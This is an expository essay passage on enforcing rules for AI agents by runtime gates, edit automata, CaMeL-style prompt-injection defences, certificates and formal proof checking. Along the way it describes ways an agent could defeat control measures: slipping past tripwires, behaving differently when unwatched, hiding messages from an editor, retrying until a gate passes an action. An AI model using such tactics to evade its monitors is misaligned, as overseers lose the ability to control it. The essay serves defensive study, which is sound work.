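Both are safety properties in the ordinary sense. Basin and colleagues also show that a computer can determine whether a rule written as a finite automaton, like the one above, is enforceable and, if so, construct the gate. For some more expressive ways of writing rules, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a rule is enforceable.

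The A340 rule fails their test, so a checker that detected the missed one-hour deadline could only have raised an alarm. The alarm could still have helped if the deadline left the crew enough time to move the fuel by other means. Similarly, if the finance company wants queries answered within an hour, a checker could pass any query still open after 50 minutes to a member of staff. The checker would then be doing part of the work itself, which goes beyond halting.

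A gate on an AI agent can observe but not prevent many events, such as the arrival of a stranger's email, an administrator's change to the agent's permissions, and whatever a recipient does with a message after delivery. It cannot enforce a rule that no recipient may forward a summary, although it can control who receives the summary.

### Rules that compare several runs

The first step of Schneider's argument requires that each run can be judged against a rule without looking at other runs, and some rules do not meet this requirement. The most important are rules about *information flow*, which limit what an observer can learn about a secret from a system's behaviour.

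If the finance agent signs off "Kind regards" when a customer's balance is above £10,000 and "Regards" when it is below, an outsider who knows the pattern can tell from any email which side of £10,000 the balance is on. Yet no single email breaks a rule, because both sign-offs are ordinary. The leak comes from the difference between this run and the one that would have occurred with a balance on the other side of £10,000.

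A gate can also cause a violation of an information-flow rule by removing some of the possible runs, which can never happen with a safety property. Suppose an agent chose its sign-off at random, so that the sign-off revealed nothing about the customer. A gate meant to keep the sign-off independent of wealth, but which halted the run whenever a rich customer got a "Regards", would create a correlation between the two.

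Practical gates avoid this problem by enforcing a stricter rule on single runs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) outlines the usual method for AI agents, in which every piece of data carries a label. The label can record who may read the data (confidentiality) or whether it came from a trusted source (integrity). Anything the system computes from the data inherits the label, and a gate checks the labels against a policy before each action. The two-state automaton is a crude version with one label for the whole run.

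A checker that follows only the steps a program takes can easily get the labels wrong, because it can miss a secret's influence on the steps the program doesn't take. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains this problem and responds with a small programming language for AI agents and a theorem about every program that can be written in it. Roughly, if two inputs differ only in ways that an observer isn't allowed to know about, the observer has the same chance of seeing each possible outcome, except that the program may fail to finish on one of the inputs. An explicit command can relax one kind of label, such as integrity, without weakening the guarantee for the other kind. A computer has checked the proof, which covers the program that calls the language model and so does not depend on how the model behaves. This is a design-time proof about many runs at once, which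 Schneider's result suggests such a rule would need.

### Analysing, checking and rewriting programs

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), compared runtime checking with two alternatives that act before the program runs. *Static analysis* examines the program and either accepts or rejects it, as the verifiers of neural networks do. *Program rewriting* changes the program so that it can't break the rule. The changed program must always comply, and if the original already complied, the change must leave its behaviour equivalent. Four rules for arbitrary programs show the differences:

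| Rule | Static analysis | Runtime checking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program finishes within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It never writes to the part of the disk that starts the computer | No | Yes | Yes |
| It behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| There is at least one input on which it finishes | No | No | No |

The disk rule shows why runtime checking is attractive. No algorithm can inspect an arbitrary program and always determine whether it will ever write to the forbidden area. A gate doesn't need to predict this, because it can block the write when the program attempts it.

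In this model a gate can enforce everything that static analysis can, because it can read the program's text and run the same analysis when the program loads. Hamlen and colleagues still see practical reasons to prefer static analysis where it works, since it doesn't slow the program down and it finds faults before there is partly finished work to undo. Their negative results concern arbitrary programs. A single neural network with a bounded set of inputs is simpler, and the main obstacle to analysing it is the amount of computation it takes. An agent that calls a network repeatedly, stores notes and runs its own code is much closer to an arbitrary program.

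The secret file rule is about information flow. Administrators don't want a program that lists a folder's contents to react to one particular file. To detect a violation, a gate would have to determine what the program would have done without the file. Running a second copy alongside doesn't solve this, because two runs can be equivalent without matching step for step, and the gate might have to wait indefinitely for one to catch up. A rewriter can enforce the rule without determining how the program would have behaved, by changing it so that every folder listing omits the file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and one that would have reacted to it no longer can.

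These papers are about conventional software, but their reasoning seems to extend to a common requirement for AI models, that a model behave the same whether or not it thinks it is watched. This is an inference, based on the requirement having the same form as the secret file rule, with the presence of a watcher in place of the file. Suppose the finance agent thinks it is watched and refuses a supplier's request to backdate an invoice. An agent that always refuses would produce this run, and so would one that refuses only when it thinks someone is watching. Telling them apart would require a run in which the agent gets the same request and thinks it is unwatched, and that run never took place. A gate also has nothing to block, because refusing is the right thing to do.

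Rewriting is harder here than for the secret file. The program can learn about the file only from a folder listing, which is easy to filter, but an agent might infer from almost anything it reads that it is being watched. A language model's outputs are also partly random, so two runs can differ by chance, and the requirement has to be about how often each behaviour occurs. The company could run the agent many times with and without signs of a watcher and compare the results, but this would only test whether the agent meets the requirement, without enforcing it.

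The company may not need the comparison. If a gate applies the same rule to every outgoing email, it blocks any record it detects, even when the agent would leak records only when unwatched. This works when someone can specify what an unwatched agent must not do, but it doesn't help if the agent does slightly worse work when it thinks nobody will look.

### Halting, holding back and editing

Schneider's gate can only halt a run. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) examines what a gate gains from a wider choice of responses. In the paper, a gate must be *sound*, meaning that everything it lets out obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. For example, a gate that blocks all email is sound but not transparent.

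A tripwire is a runtime check that shuts down an AI system if it detects signs of dangerous activity. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described tripwires as diagnostic tests, possibly run without the system's knowledge. He regarded them mainly as a temporary safeguard during development and doubted that they could contain a full superintelligence, which might find a way around any tripwire. He also observed that a tripwire achieves nothing if the developers respond to a shutdown by making a token change and restarting the system.

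Schneider's result applies directly to a tripwire, which enforces the rule that a run does not continue past a chosen sign. This rule is a safety property as long as the sign is a definite event. Whether the tripwire prevents harm depends on how reliably the sign accompanies the harm and whether halting is itself safe. If the sign is the opening of a fake customer record, an agent that opens only genuine records can leak them without triggering the shutdown.

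Gates can also suppress a single action and let the run continue. Ligatti and colleagues model this with an *edit automaton*, which responds to each proposed action by suppressing it or inserting an action of its own. Every other response combines these two operations. The automaton allows an action by inserting a copy and suppressing the original, and it halts a program by suppressing every action from then on.

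An edit automaton can enforce more than a gate that can only halt, because it can hold actions back. Suppose the rule is that an agent which does anything must eventually file an audit entry. This is a liveness property, so a gate that can only halt can't enforce it. An edit automaton can withhold each action while making it appear to the agent that the action has gone ahead. If the agent files the entry, the automaton releases everything in order. If the agent never files it, the withheld actions never take effect in the outside world, so the rule holds even without an entry.

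This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do, so in a run that satisfies the property, the automaton keeps reaching points where it can release what it has held. All safety properties qualify, as do some liveness properties and rules about complete transactions. A rule that the agent must eventually close every file it opens does not qualify. An agent that always opens the next file before closing the last one obeys the rule, but its files are never all closed at once, so the automaton never reaches a point where it can safely release everything it has held.

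The model applies only when the automaton can hold an action back without the agent needing its real result. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample. If the agent's next step depends on the recipient's reply, the automaton must either send the message, which it can't undo, or stop the work. Actions whose effect depends on when they occur raise the same problem.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate of this kind for AI agents. Its motivating example is an agent that follows an online guide to set up a software project and saves a script that will run later. The script might be ordinary or an attack, and a gate that must decide immediately will either block legitimate work or let attacks through. KAIROS saves the script to a copy of the files that only the agent can reach, lets the agent continue, and decides before the change becomes irreversible. It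 can also delay some network requests, but if the agent needs the real response, KAIROS must decide before sending the request. A written policy settles the clear cases, and a language model or a person settles the rest.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks hidden in the data, KAIROS reduced the success rate of attacks from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. The agent completed 85.1 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7 per cent when it had no protection. A strict version that refused anything not approved under the written policy completed only 42.7 per cent, and it stopped no more attacks, allowing for random variation. Hempel and colleagues guarantee that nothing leaves before the gate releases it, but not that the gate releases the right things, since that depends partly on a language model's judgement.

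### Trusted editing

An edit automaton can also suppress one action and insert another in its place. This is the formal counterpart of trusted editing, but the formal guarantee doesn't extend to trusted editing. Ligatti and colleagues' automaton is sound because it can test whether any given finite run obeys the rule, and it releases only what passes. A small language model that edits the finance agent's drafts usually has no such test, so it changes whatever it classifies as wrong. The arrangement itself ensures only that every email has been through the editor, so any assurance about the content has to come from evidence about the editor.

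If the editor wrote each email from scratch, the result would be as trustworthy as the editor's other work, but the company would have no use for the more capable agent. The editor instead keeps most of the draft, including anything harmful that it doesn't recognise. It can miss a wrong figure that looks plausible, or a summary that leaves out an overdue loan, since nothing in the draft shows that the loan is missing. Rewording a draft would probably destroy a message hidden in the choice of words, but it would preserve one carried by the content, such as which customers the agent chose to mention.

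The difficulty grows with the task. Suppose the agent forecasts late payments by a method that the editor can't check. The editor could leave the forecast alone, but then the editing adds no protection. It could substitute a simpler forecast that it can check, but the company would lose the accuracy it was using the stronger model to get. Or it could pass the forecast to a person, who may not be able to check it either. The editor may also damage a correct draft, which is a failure of transparency in Ligatti and colleagues' sense.

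Trusted editing is therefore most useful when the editor has a narrower job that it can do completely. Removing customers' names and balances from a draft is much easier than writing the draft, and the company can check the result with an ordinary gate. In less clear-cut cases, it is an open question how far anyone can rely on the editor's judgement, as it is for AI monitors and gates.

### CaMeL: changing the agent to make the property enforceable

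The options so far leave the agent as it is. Developers can also rebuild the agent so that a gate can enforce a property it otherwise couldn't. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues did this in 2025 with CaMeL, which they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an outsider hides in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Language models don't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from other text that looks like instructions. The company running the agent wants a guarantee that an outsider's text can't change what the agent tries to do. This is an information-flow rule, because it compares runs in which the text differs, and a gate on an ordinary agent can't enforce it directly.

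CaMeL separates planning from reading. Suppose a member of staff asks the agent to send a customer's balance to the account manager named in the file. The request then goes through these steps:

1. A *privileged* model receives the request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that opens the file, finds the manager's address and the balance, and sends the email. It never receives the contents of the file.
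2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and stores whatever the tools return as variables.
3. Where the program has to extract something from free text, such as the manager's address, a *quarantined* model reads the text and returns a value. This model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the text can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter keeps a record with each value. *SPA* (2026) describes these records, called *capabilities*, as showing where the data came from and who may receive it. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks them against that tool's policy.

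The plan is complete before the file is opened, so nothing in the file can add a step to it. The text can still influence which planned branch the program takes, and it can corrupt a value, for example by making the quarantined model return the wrong address. If a policy allows the balance to go only to certain staff, the interpreter refuses to send it anywhere else. An information-flow rule that no gate could enforce alone is now enforced partly by how the agent is built and partly by a check that a gate can make on one action at a time.

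Like the rewriter that hides the secret file, CaMeL doesn't have to detect whether anything would have gone wrong. But the rewriter leaves a well-behaved program's work intact, while CaMeL often doesn't, because keeping text from strangers out of the planning also keeps out text the agent needs.

Independent reruns of CaMeL show the effect on both attacks and user tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, adapted CaMeL's published code to AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *MetaPermit* (2026), which presents another rival system, found that much of CaMeL's protection came from runs in which both the attack and the user's task failed. The privileged model has to write one complete, correctly written program, but it often wrote a valid program that did only part of the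 task. How often this happens depends on the model.

Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks also halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that it completed. Their own agent, with its checks always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with the checks off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. So part of the drop seems to come from how CaMeL implements its checks rather than from checking labels as such.

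CaMeL lowers task success less with better models, but the loss doesn't disappear. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026), which shares an author with the CaMeL paper, tested CaMeL in systems where a lead agent delegates to several others. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. No policies were switched on in these tests, so the figures include the loss from planning in advance but not any loss from policy checks.

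In most of the lost tasks, the agent had to read something before it could know what to do next. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected problem in a file can decide to open another file. A CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for the problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues also describe runs in which one agent couldn't find data for the exact machine or dates the user had specified, so it returned data for something close. The program had been written before the substitution and carried on with the wrong data. Hempel and colleagues report that, on open-ended tasks, defences that fix their plan in advance completed almost no work. In the finance company, CaMeL suits a request like "send this balance to the account manager" but not one like "deal with whatever the supplier's latest email asks for".

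For the strongest models, the benefit is also harder to see in test results. Across the five models, CaMeL reduced the success rate of attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent, but no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may reflect weak attacks in the benchmark, since more persistent attackers in large-scale trials have succeeded against every leading model. CaMeL's protection against added steps has the advantage of not depending on how persuasive the hidden text is. Its protection of the data is only as good as the policies, which *SPA* notes that someone has to write correctly and completely for each tool.

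The remaining successful attacks show that combining CaMeL agents differs from combining the gates that Schneider studied. Two gates for safety properties can work side by side and enforce both rules, but several agents that each use CaMeL can be insecure together, because text that one agent handles as data can reach another as an instruction. When Peters-Gill and colleagues kept instructions and data separate in every call between agents, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded. A company that adds a second agent would have to extend this separation to it before relying on the guarantee for the two together.

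## Results that are easier to check than to produce

A gate on outgoing email has to recognise bad messages, and it may miss some. For some kinds of work, a better method is to have the component supply evidence that each answer is right and have a small program check that evidence. A wrong answer then can't pass, whether it comes from a bug, a bad guess or a hostile component. This method comes closest to directly replacing design-time proofs with runtime checks, and it is much older than modern AI.

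### Programs that check other programs

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave the idea a precise form in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, which they first presented in 1989. Suppose a program P is meant to compute a function f. A *program checker* for f is a second program that receives an input x. It may run P on x and on other inputs of its choice, and it may toss coins. For every possible P, and for any number k that the user picks, it must meet two requirements:

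- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.
- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker reports a fault with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

With k set to 20, the checker misses a wrong answer less than one time in a million. This bound holds for every P, so it doesn't depend on what the component submits, as the argument for runtime checks requires. If P is right on x but wrong somewhere else, the definition allows the checker to return either verdict.

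In Blum and Kannan's best-known example, the program P decides whether two networks of dots and lines are the same apart from the labels on the dots. If P answers yes, the checker uses further runs of P to work out which dot corresponds to which, then compares the networks line by line. If P answers no, there is no matching to inspect, so the checker picks one of the two networks by tossing a coin, shuffles its labels, and has P compare the result with the first network. If the networks differ, a correct P's answer always shows which one the checker shuffled. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of one is indistinguishable from a shuffled copy of the other, so P's answer can be no better than a guess, and each round has a one-in-two chance of exposing the wrong answer. This test works even if P stores earlier rounds and is designed to fool the checker.

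The checker must also do much less work of its own than any known program for f. Otherwise a designer could write a second program for f and compare the results, and the second program might repeat the first one's mistake.

The text of a US research grant, reproduced on Grantome, describes program checking as "a healthy compromise" between verification, which is hard, and testing, which gives no mathematical guarantee. According to the grant, designing a checker for a problem is about as hard as designing an algorithm for it. The method saves effort later, because one checker works for every program written for that problem.

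### Answers that come with certificates

It is often simpler to have the program also output evidence that its answer is right. For an input x, a *certifying algorithm* returns an answer y and a *certificate* w, and a checker tests whether w proves that y is the right answer for x.

Take the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. The program answers 18 and gives the numbers 4 and −5 as its certificate. The checker does two things:

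1. It confirms that 18 divides both numbers: 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18.
2. It confirms that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1,008 − 990 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18. So no common divisor can be larger than 18, and the answer is right. If the program had answered 9, it would have passed step 1, since 9 divides both numbers. But it would have failed step 2 with any certificate, because adding and subtracting multiples of 252 and 198 always gives a multiple of 18.

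The program can find 4 and −5 with little extra work by using a slightly extended version of Euclid's method. The user gains an argument short enough to follow completely, although checking isn't much quicker than computing here because Euclid's method needs only four divisions for these numbers.

Someone still has to prove, once, that a certificate that passes the test guarantees a correct answer. In the example, that proof is the remark about common divisors. It is a design-time proof, but it is about arithmetic, not the program, so the owner can change the program without redoing the proof. Mehlhorn points out that the owner can even keep the program secret and publish only the checker.

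*Certifying Algorithms*, a set of slides by Mehlhorn, gives another example, which is deciding whether the dots of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. A conventional program outputs yes or no, while a certifying one outputs a colouring if the answer is yes and a loop with an odd number of dots if it is no, since two colours can't alternate around such a loop. The standard algorithm needs only a small change to produce these outputs.

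Kurt Mehlhorn traces the concept back to al-Khwarizmi's way of checking a multiplication. He and Stefan Näher made it the design principle of a large software library, LEDA, in 1995, and in 2010 they published an 80-page survey of the field with Ross McConnell and Pascal Schweitzer. LEDA also shows why certificates are useful. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, the library's test of whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines contained an error that was found only after years of intensive use. Testing had been of limited help because a tester needs inputs whose answers are already known, whereas a certificate exposes a wrong answer the first time it occurs.

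Where certificates exist, most of the five conditions for replacing a design-time proof with a runtime check are easy to meet. The certificate contains everything the checker needs, and a correct checker misses none of the wrong answers the component submits. If an answer fails the check, the fallback is to discard it, which is safe unless someone urgently needs an answer.

The check prevents wrong answers from being accepted, but it doesn't guarantee an answer. Eventually getting one is a liveness property, and a program that never produces a valid certificate lacks it, even though none of its wrong answers are accepted. The check also covers only the answer, not what the program does while producing it. If the finance agent emails a customer record to a stranger while working out a correctly certified total, the check doesn't prevent the leak.

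### Checking code instead of its producer

Computer scientists have applied the same idea to software from untrusted sources. In 1997 Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described how a computer can safely accept a program from a stranger:

1. The host, meaning the computer that will run the program, publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the memory assigned to it.
2. The producer sends the program along with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
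3. The host works out, from the program itself, what would have to be true for the program to be safe. It then checks that the proof establishes exactly that.

If someone alters the program in transit, the statement to be proved usually changes too, and the old proof fails the check. If the proof still passes, the altered program is also safe. The host therefore needs no cryptography or outside authority.

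Necula and Lee (1996) had already tried this on packet filters in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. Packet filters are small programs that select network messages inside the core of an operating system, where one stray memory access can crash the machine. The system spent one to three milliseconds validating each filter's proof, then ran the filter with no further checks.

The title of that paper seems to present proof-carrying code as the reverse, a way to replace runtime checks with design-time proofs. Whether it is depends on which part of the system counts as the component. The method supplies a design-time proof about every run of the filter, but it checks only one piece of output from whoever wrote the filter, and the host needs no assurance about the writer. An AI model that writes code is in the writer's position, so nobody has to prove anything about the model if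 each program it writes arrives with a valid proof.

A compiler, which turns the code people write into instructions for a processor, is a producer of the same kind. A proof that a compiler is correct must cover every program it might translate. In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed *translation validation*, in which a separate tool examines each translation as it happens and tries to prove that the output does the same as the input. Developers can then change the compiler without redoing a proof. The tool can raise false alarms, because it may fail to find a proof for a correct translation. In 2021, Nuno Lopes and colleagues reported finding 47 new bugs by running such a tool, Alive2, over the test suite of the widely used LLVM compiler.

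In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs while avoiding constructs whose meaning the language leaves open. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. Each program had only one correct output, so a disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid input and also produced wrong code without warning.

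A disagreement could come from a badly formed test program. Csmith did have bugs, but in *Who Fuzzes the Fuzzer?* Regehr reported finding ten or more compiler bugs for each Csmith bug.

One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which Xavier Leroy and colleagues had proved correct. Csmith found faults in it, but in parts that the proof did not cover. In one case, CompCert's formal description of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that the processor doesn't have. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, although they found some in the middle stages of every other compiler. By early 2011, they had used about six years of processor time to test the version then under development and had found no wrong translations.

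This is good evidence for proof, but CompCert's developers had already used some checking. Instead of proving the algorithm that assigns variables to the processor's registers, they proved a small checker for its results. Regehr, who worked on the Csmith study, wrote that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right. Neither the proof nor the checker can establish that those descriptions are right.

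### Mathematics found by AI

The largest current use of the idea is in mathematics. A *proof assistant* is a program in which people write theorems and proofs in a formal language, in enough detail for a computer to check each step by fixed rules. The *kernel*, the part of the program that checks the steps, is small compared with the proofs it handles. It checks a proof the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it.

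The proofs are now too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines in the proof assistant Lean. They contain 29,500 intermediate theorems and a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995. Wiles's proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it.

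Unlike that theorem, the Riemann Hypothesis was not known to be true until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, published a proof found with Claude. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the function's zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. As Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, no paper came with it apart from a four-page note, so a referee had nothing to read in the usual way.

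One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The communities had confirmed four things:

- **The statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had gone over it carefully.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors, and all of them obtained the same exported file.
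- **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers wrote a separate file containing the hypothesis and importing only Mathlib, and two independent tools found that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel accepted the exported proof, as did several independent checkers written in different programming languages.

Nobody had to judge Claude's reliability or understand the argument to reach this verdict. A day is very fast for a famous problem that, Maier notes, attracts claimed proofs every year, almost all of them wrong.

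### What the proof checker leaves unchecked

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to read the statement to check that it means what mathematicians intended. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the statement is very short. In words, Mathlib's version is that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

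This statement excludes the point 1, where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one there. That value is not zero, so the exclusion is only a precaution and doesn't change what the statement means. Division by zero also needs a value, so Lean sets 1/0 to 0. Someone who forgets these conventions can write a statement that looks right but is true for a trivial reason.

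Alpöge's release also covers a related family, the Dirichlet L-functions, and its statement about them uses its own wording, not Mathlib's. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes one clause at a time from this statement, which is about twenty lines long, to find out what each clause is for. In two places, a strict inequality excludes zeros that lie off the critical line. If these inequalities were not strict, the statement would be false.

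A slip of that kind is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no proof and the kernel would have rejected every attempt. A slip that makes the statement too weak is dangerous, because the kernel then accepts a valid proof of an easier problem than the one intended.

In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a public list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is about writing large numbers as sums of powers. Lean's kernel correctly accepted the proof, but the formal statement allowed 1 to count as a power (the zeroth), which made the problem much easier. The proof did not settle a harder version, posed by Erdős and three colleagues, that excludes 1.

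The invariant subspace problem carried a similar risk. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has a notion of angle as well as length, maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. In December 2026 Anthropic released Claude's proof that the answer is no. Mathematicians had found counterexamples decades earlier for the broader class of Banach spaces, so a valid proof of a formal statement about Banach spaces would only have confirmed a known result.

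Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) first checked which space the statement used. The auditors expanded each definition until only Mathlib's terms remained, and confirmed that the space was a Hilbert space. They also traced all 55,855 definitions and theorems the result depends on, and found none of the placeholders that Lean permits for missing proofs and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. They built the code in isolation and ran none of the scripts that came with it, which is a sensible precaution when evidence comes from an untrusted source.

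Kernels can be faulty too. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported that developers had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, another widely used proof assistant. Such a bug can let a false statement through. People writing proofs in good faith are unlikely to find one by accident, but an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof might. The usual precaution is to run several kernels with no code in common. The invariant subspace proof passed three, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, so a false proof would have had to get past all of them. Mehlhorn considers it feasible to verify checkers formally, but that verification is itself a proof, and relying on it means trusting whatever checks it.

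The remaining risk is small for famous problems, because the statement is short, many experts know what it should mean, and thousands of people have a reason to look for mistakes. A company that has an AI model write both the specification and the proof for its payroll software has none of these advantages, since the specification might run to hundreds of pages and perhaps two people will read it.

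### Where no certificate exists

This approach depends on answers being easier to check than to produce. Often they aren't, and sometimes only one of the possible answers is. For example, when a neural network verifier refutes a property, it can return an input that violates the property, and anyone can confirm the violation by running the network once on that input. When it proves the property, it has no such simple evidence to return, and for some networks the shortest proof may be enormous. Randomized tests like Blum and Kannan's can sometimes provide an easier check, but only for problems with the right mathematical structure.

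For much of what people want from AI models, neither answer has a certificate. The finance agent can back up a total by listing the figures it added, but it has no comparable evidence that a summary leaves out nothing important.

Judging research plans is an important example, because AI companies hope to have AI models do much of the research on making AI safe, and those models would have to choose which ideas to pursue. *TASTE*, a benchmark published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, measures how well current models can do that. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has yet designed tests for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They scored first alone and then again after discussing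 their disagreements in pairs.

The researchers' first impressions were almost useless as a standard. When one of them preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Some of the disagreement came from misreading, which discussion could correct. More came from different expectations about how AI will behave or how well a technique will carry over to new cases, and from different weightings of importance, novelty and feasibility. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after discussion, counting only judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident.

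For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that experienced researchers match the chosen answer on these clearer cases 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60 per cent of the time when allowed to reason at length and 48 per cent when not. No other model did clearly better than chance.

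The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Swapping the order of the two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question closely, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 points on pairs where both proposals addressed the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

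The 19 models tested were released between late 2025 and summer 2026. Except for Fable 5, the newer models' scores were as hard to tell from chance as the older models' scores, which gives little support to the idea that the next model will have this ability simply because it is newer. The lowest score was about 41 per cent, but with 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points either way, so scores below chance may not mean much.

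A reader commenting on *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The objection seems fair. Both the researchers and the models might have done better with more, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than 17 points.

More time wouldn't supply a certificate, though. The benchmark's answers record which proposal a researcher preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A model that scored 100 per cent would have shown that it could predict the opinions of ten people. It could still be useful as a substitute for some expert feedback. But a checker built on it would have a miss rate measured on a sample, like an ordinary email filter, without a certificate's guarantees.

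Research is easier to check when its results can be scored. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem from a pool of 24 human experts. The margin is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, but it could be measured by comparing the experiments' scores, without trusting the model's judgement.

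In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), a short essay on the forum LessWrong, frmsaul concludes that tasks whose output is a number anyone can verify are suitable for AI models, even untrusted ones. People still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and some questions are hard to turn into a number. frmsaul gives the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

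## Guarantees that hold whatever the component does

A certificate lets a checker judge an answer without any evidence about the program that produced it. Most of the finance agent's actions come with no certificate, but the company may replace the model behind its gate several times a year and wants a safety argument that stays valid each time. In September 2026, Wan and colleagues worked out what a gate must do to make such an argument possible.

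Their setting is a control system with a gate and a fallback. They want a bound on the risk that holds for every possible component, including one that has access to the system's true state and to which actions the gate would admit, and uses this information to cause harm. Such a bound also covers future models and stays valid if someone swaps the model mid-run.

### Why a miss rate for each action is not enough

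Many gates test one proposed action at a time and have a stated miss rate for each test. Suppose a plant has ten valves, all under too much pressure to open safely. The gate reads a separate, slightly unreliable gauge for each valve and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly permitting that valve to open. A controller asks to open the first valve, then the second, and continues until the gate permits one.

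If the gauges err independently, the chance that the gate gives permission at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ.

If misses are independent, the chance of at least one is 40 per cent for ten valves and 92 per cent for fifty. The miss rate for each valve is still exactly 5 per cent, but it is no longer a good measure of the risk to the plant.

The result depends on how the errors are related. If the gauges always err together, retrying leaves the risk at 5 per cent. If no two ever err at once, ten tries raise it to 50 per cent. An AI checker that reads ten rewordings of the same email will probably make partly overlapping errors, so the company can't assume that the risk is 40 per cent, or that it is only 5 per cent.

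This can happen even if the controller has no bad intentions, because agents routinely try again after a refusal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes this as normal operation for its programming agent, with an automated check blocking risky actions "while Claude looks for another route".

Retrying can also make a pass weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones, and a component produces 1,000 answers. If half are right, the checker passes 500 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so about 5 per cent of what passes is wrong. If only 1 per cent are right, it passes 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so about 83 per cent of what passes is wrong. More tries make a pass more likely, but they don't improve these proportions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a 2026 paper on language models, likewise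 finds that success levels off at the share of passes that are right, however many answers the model produces.

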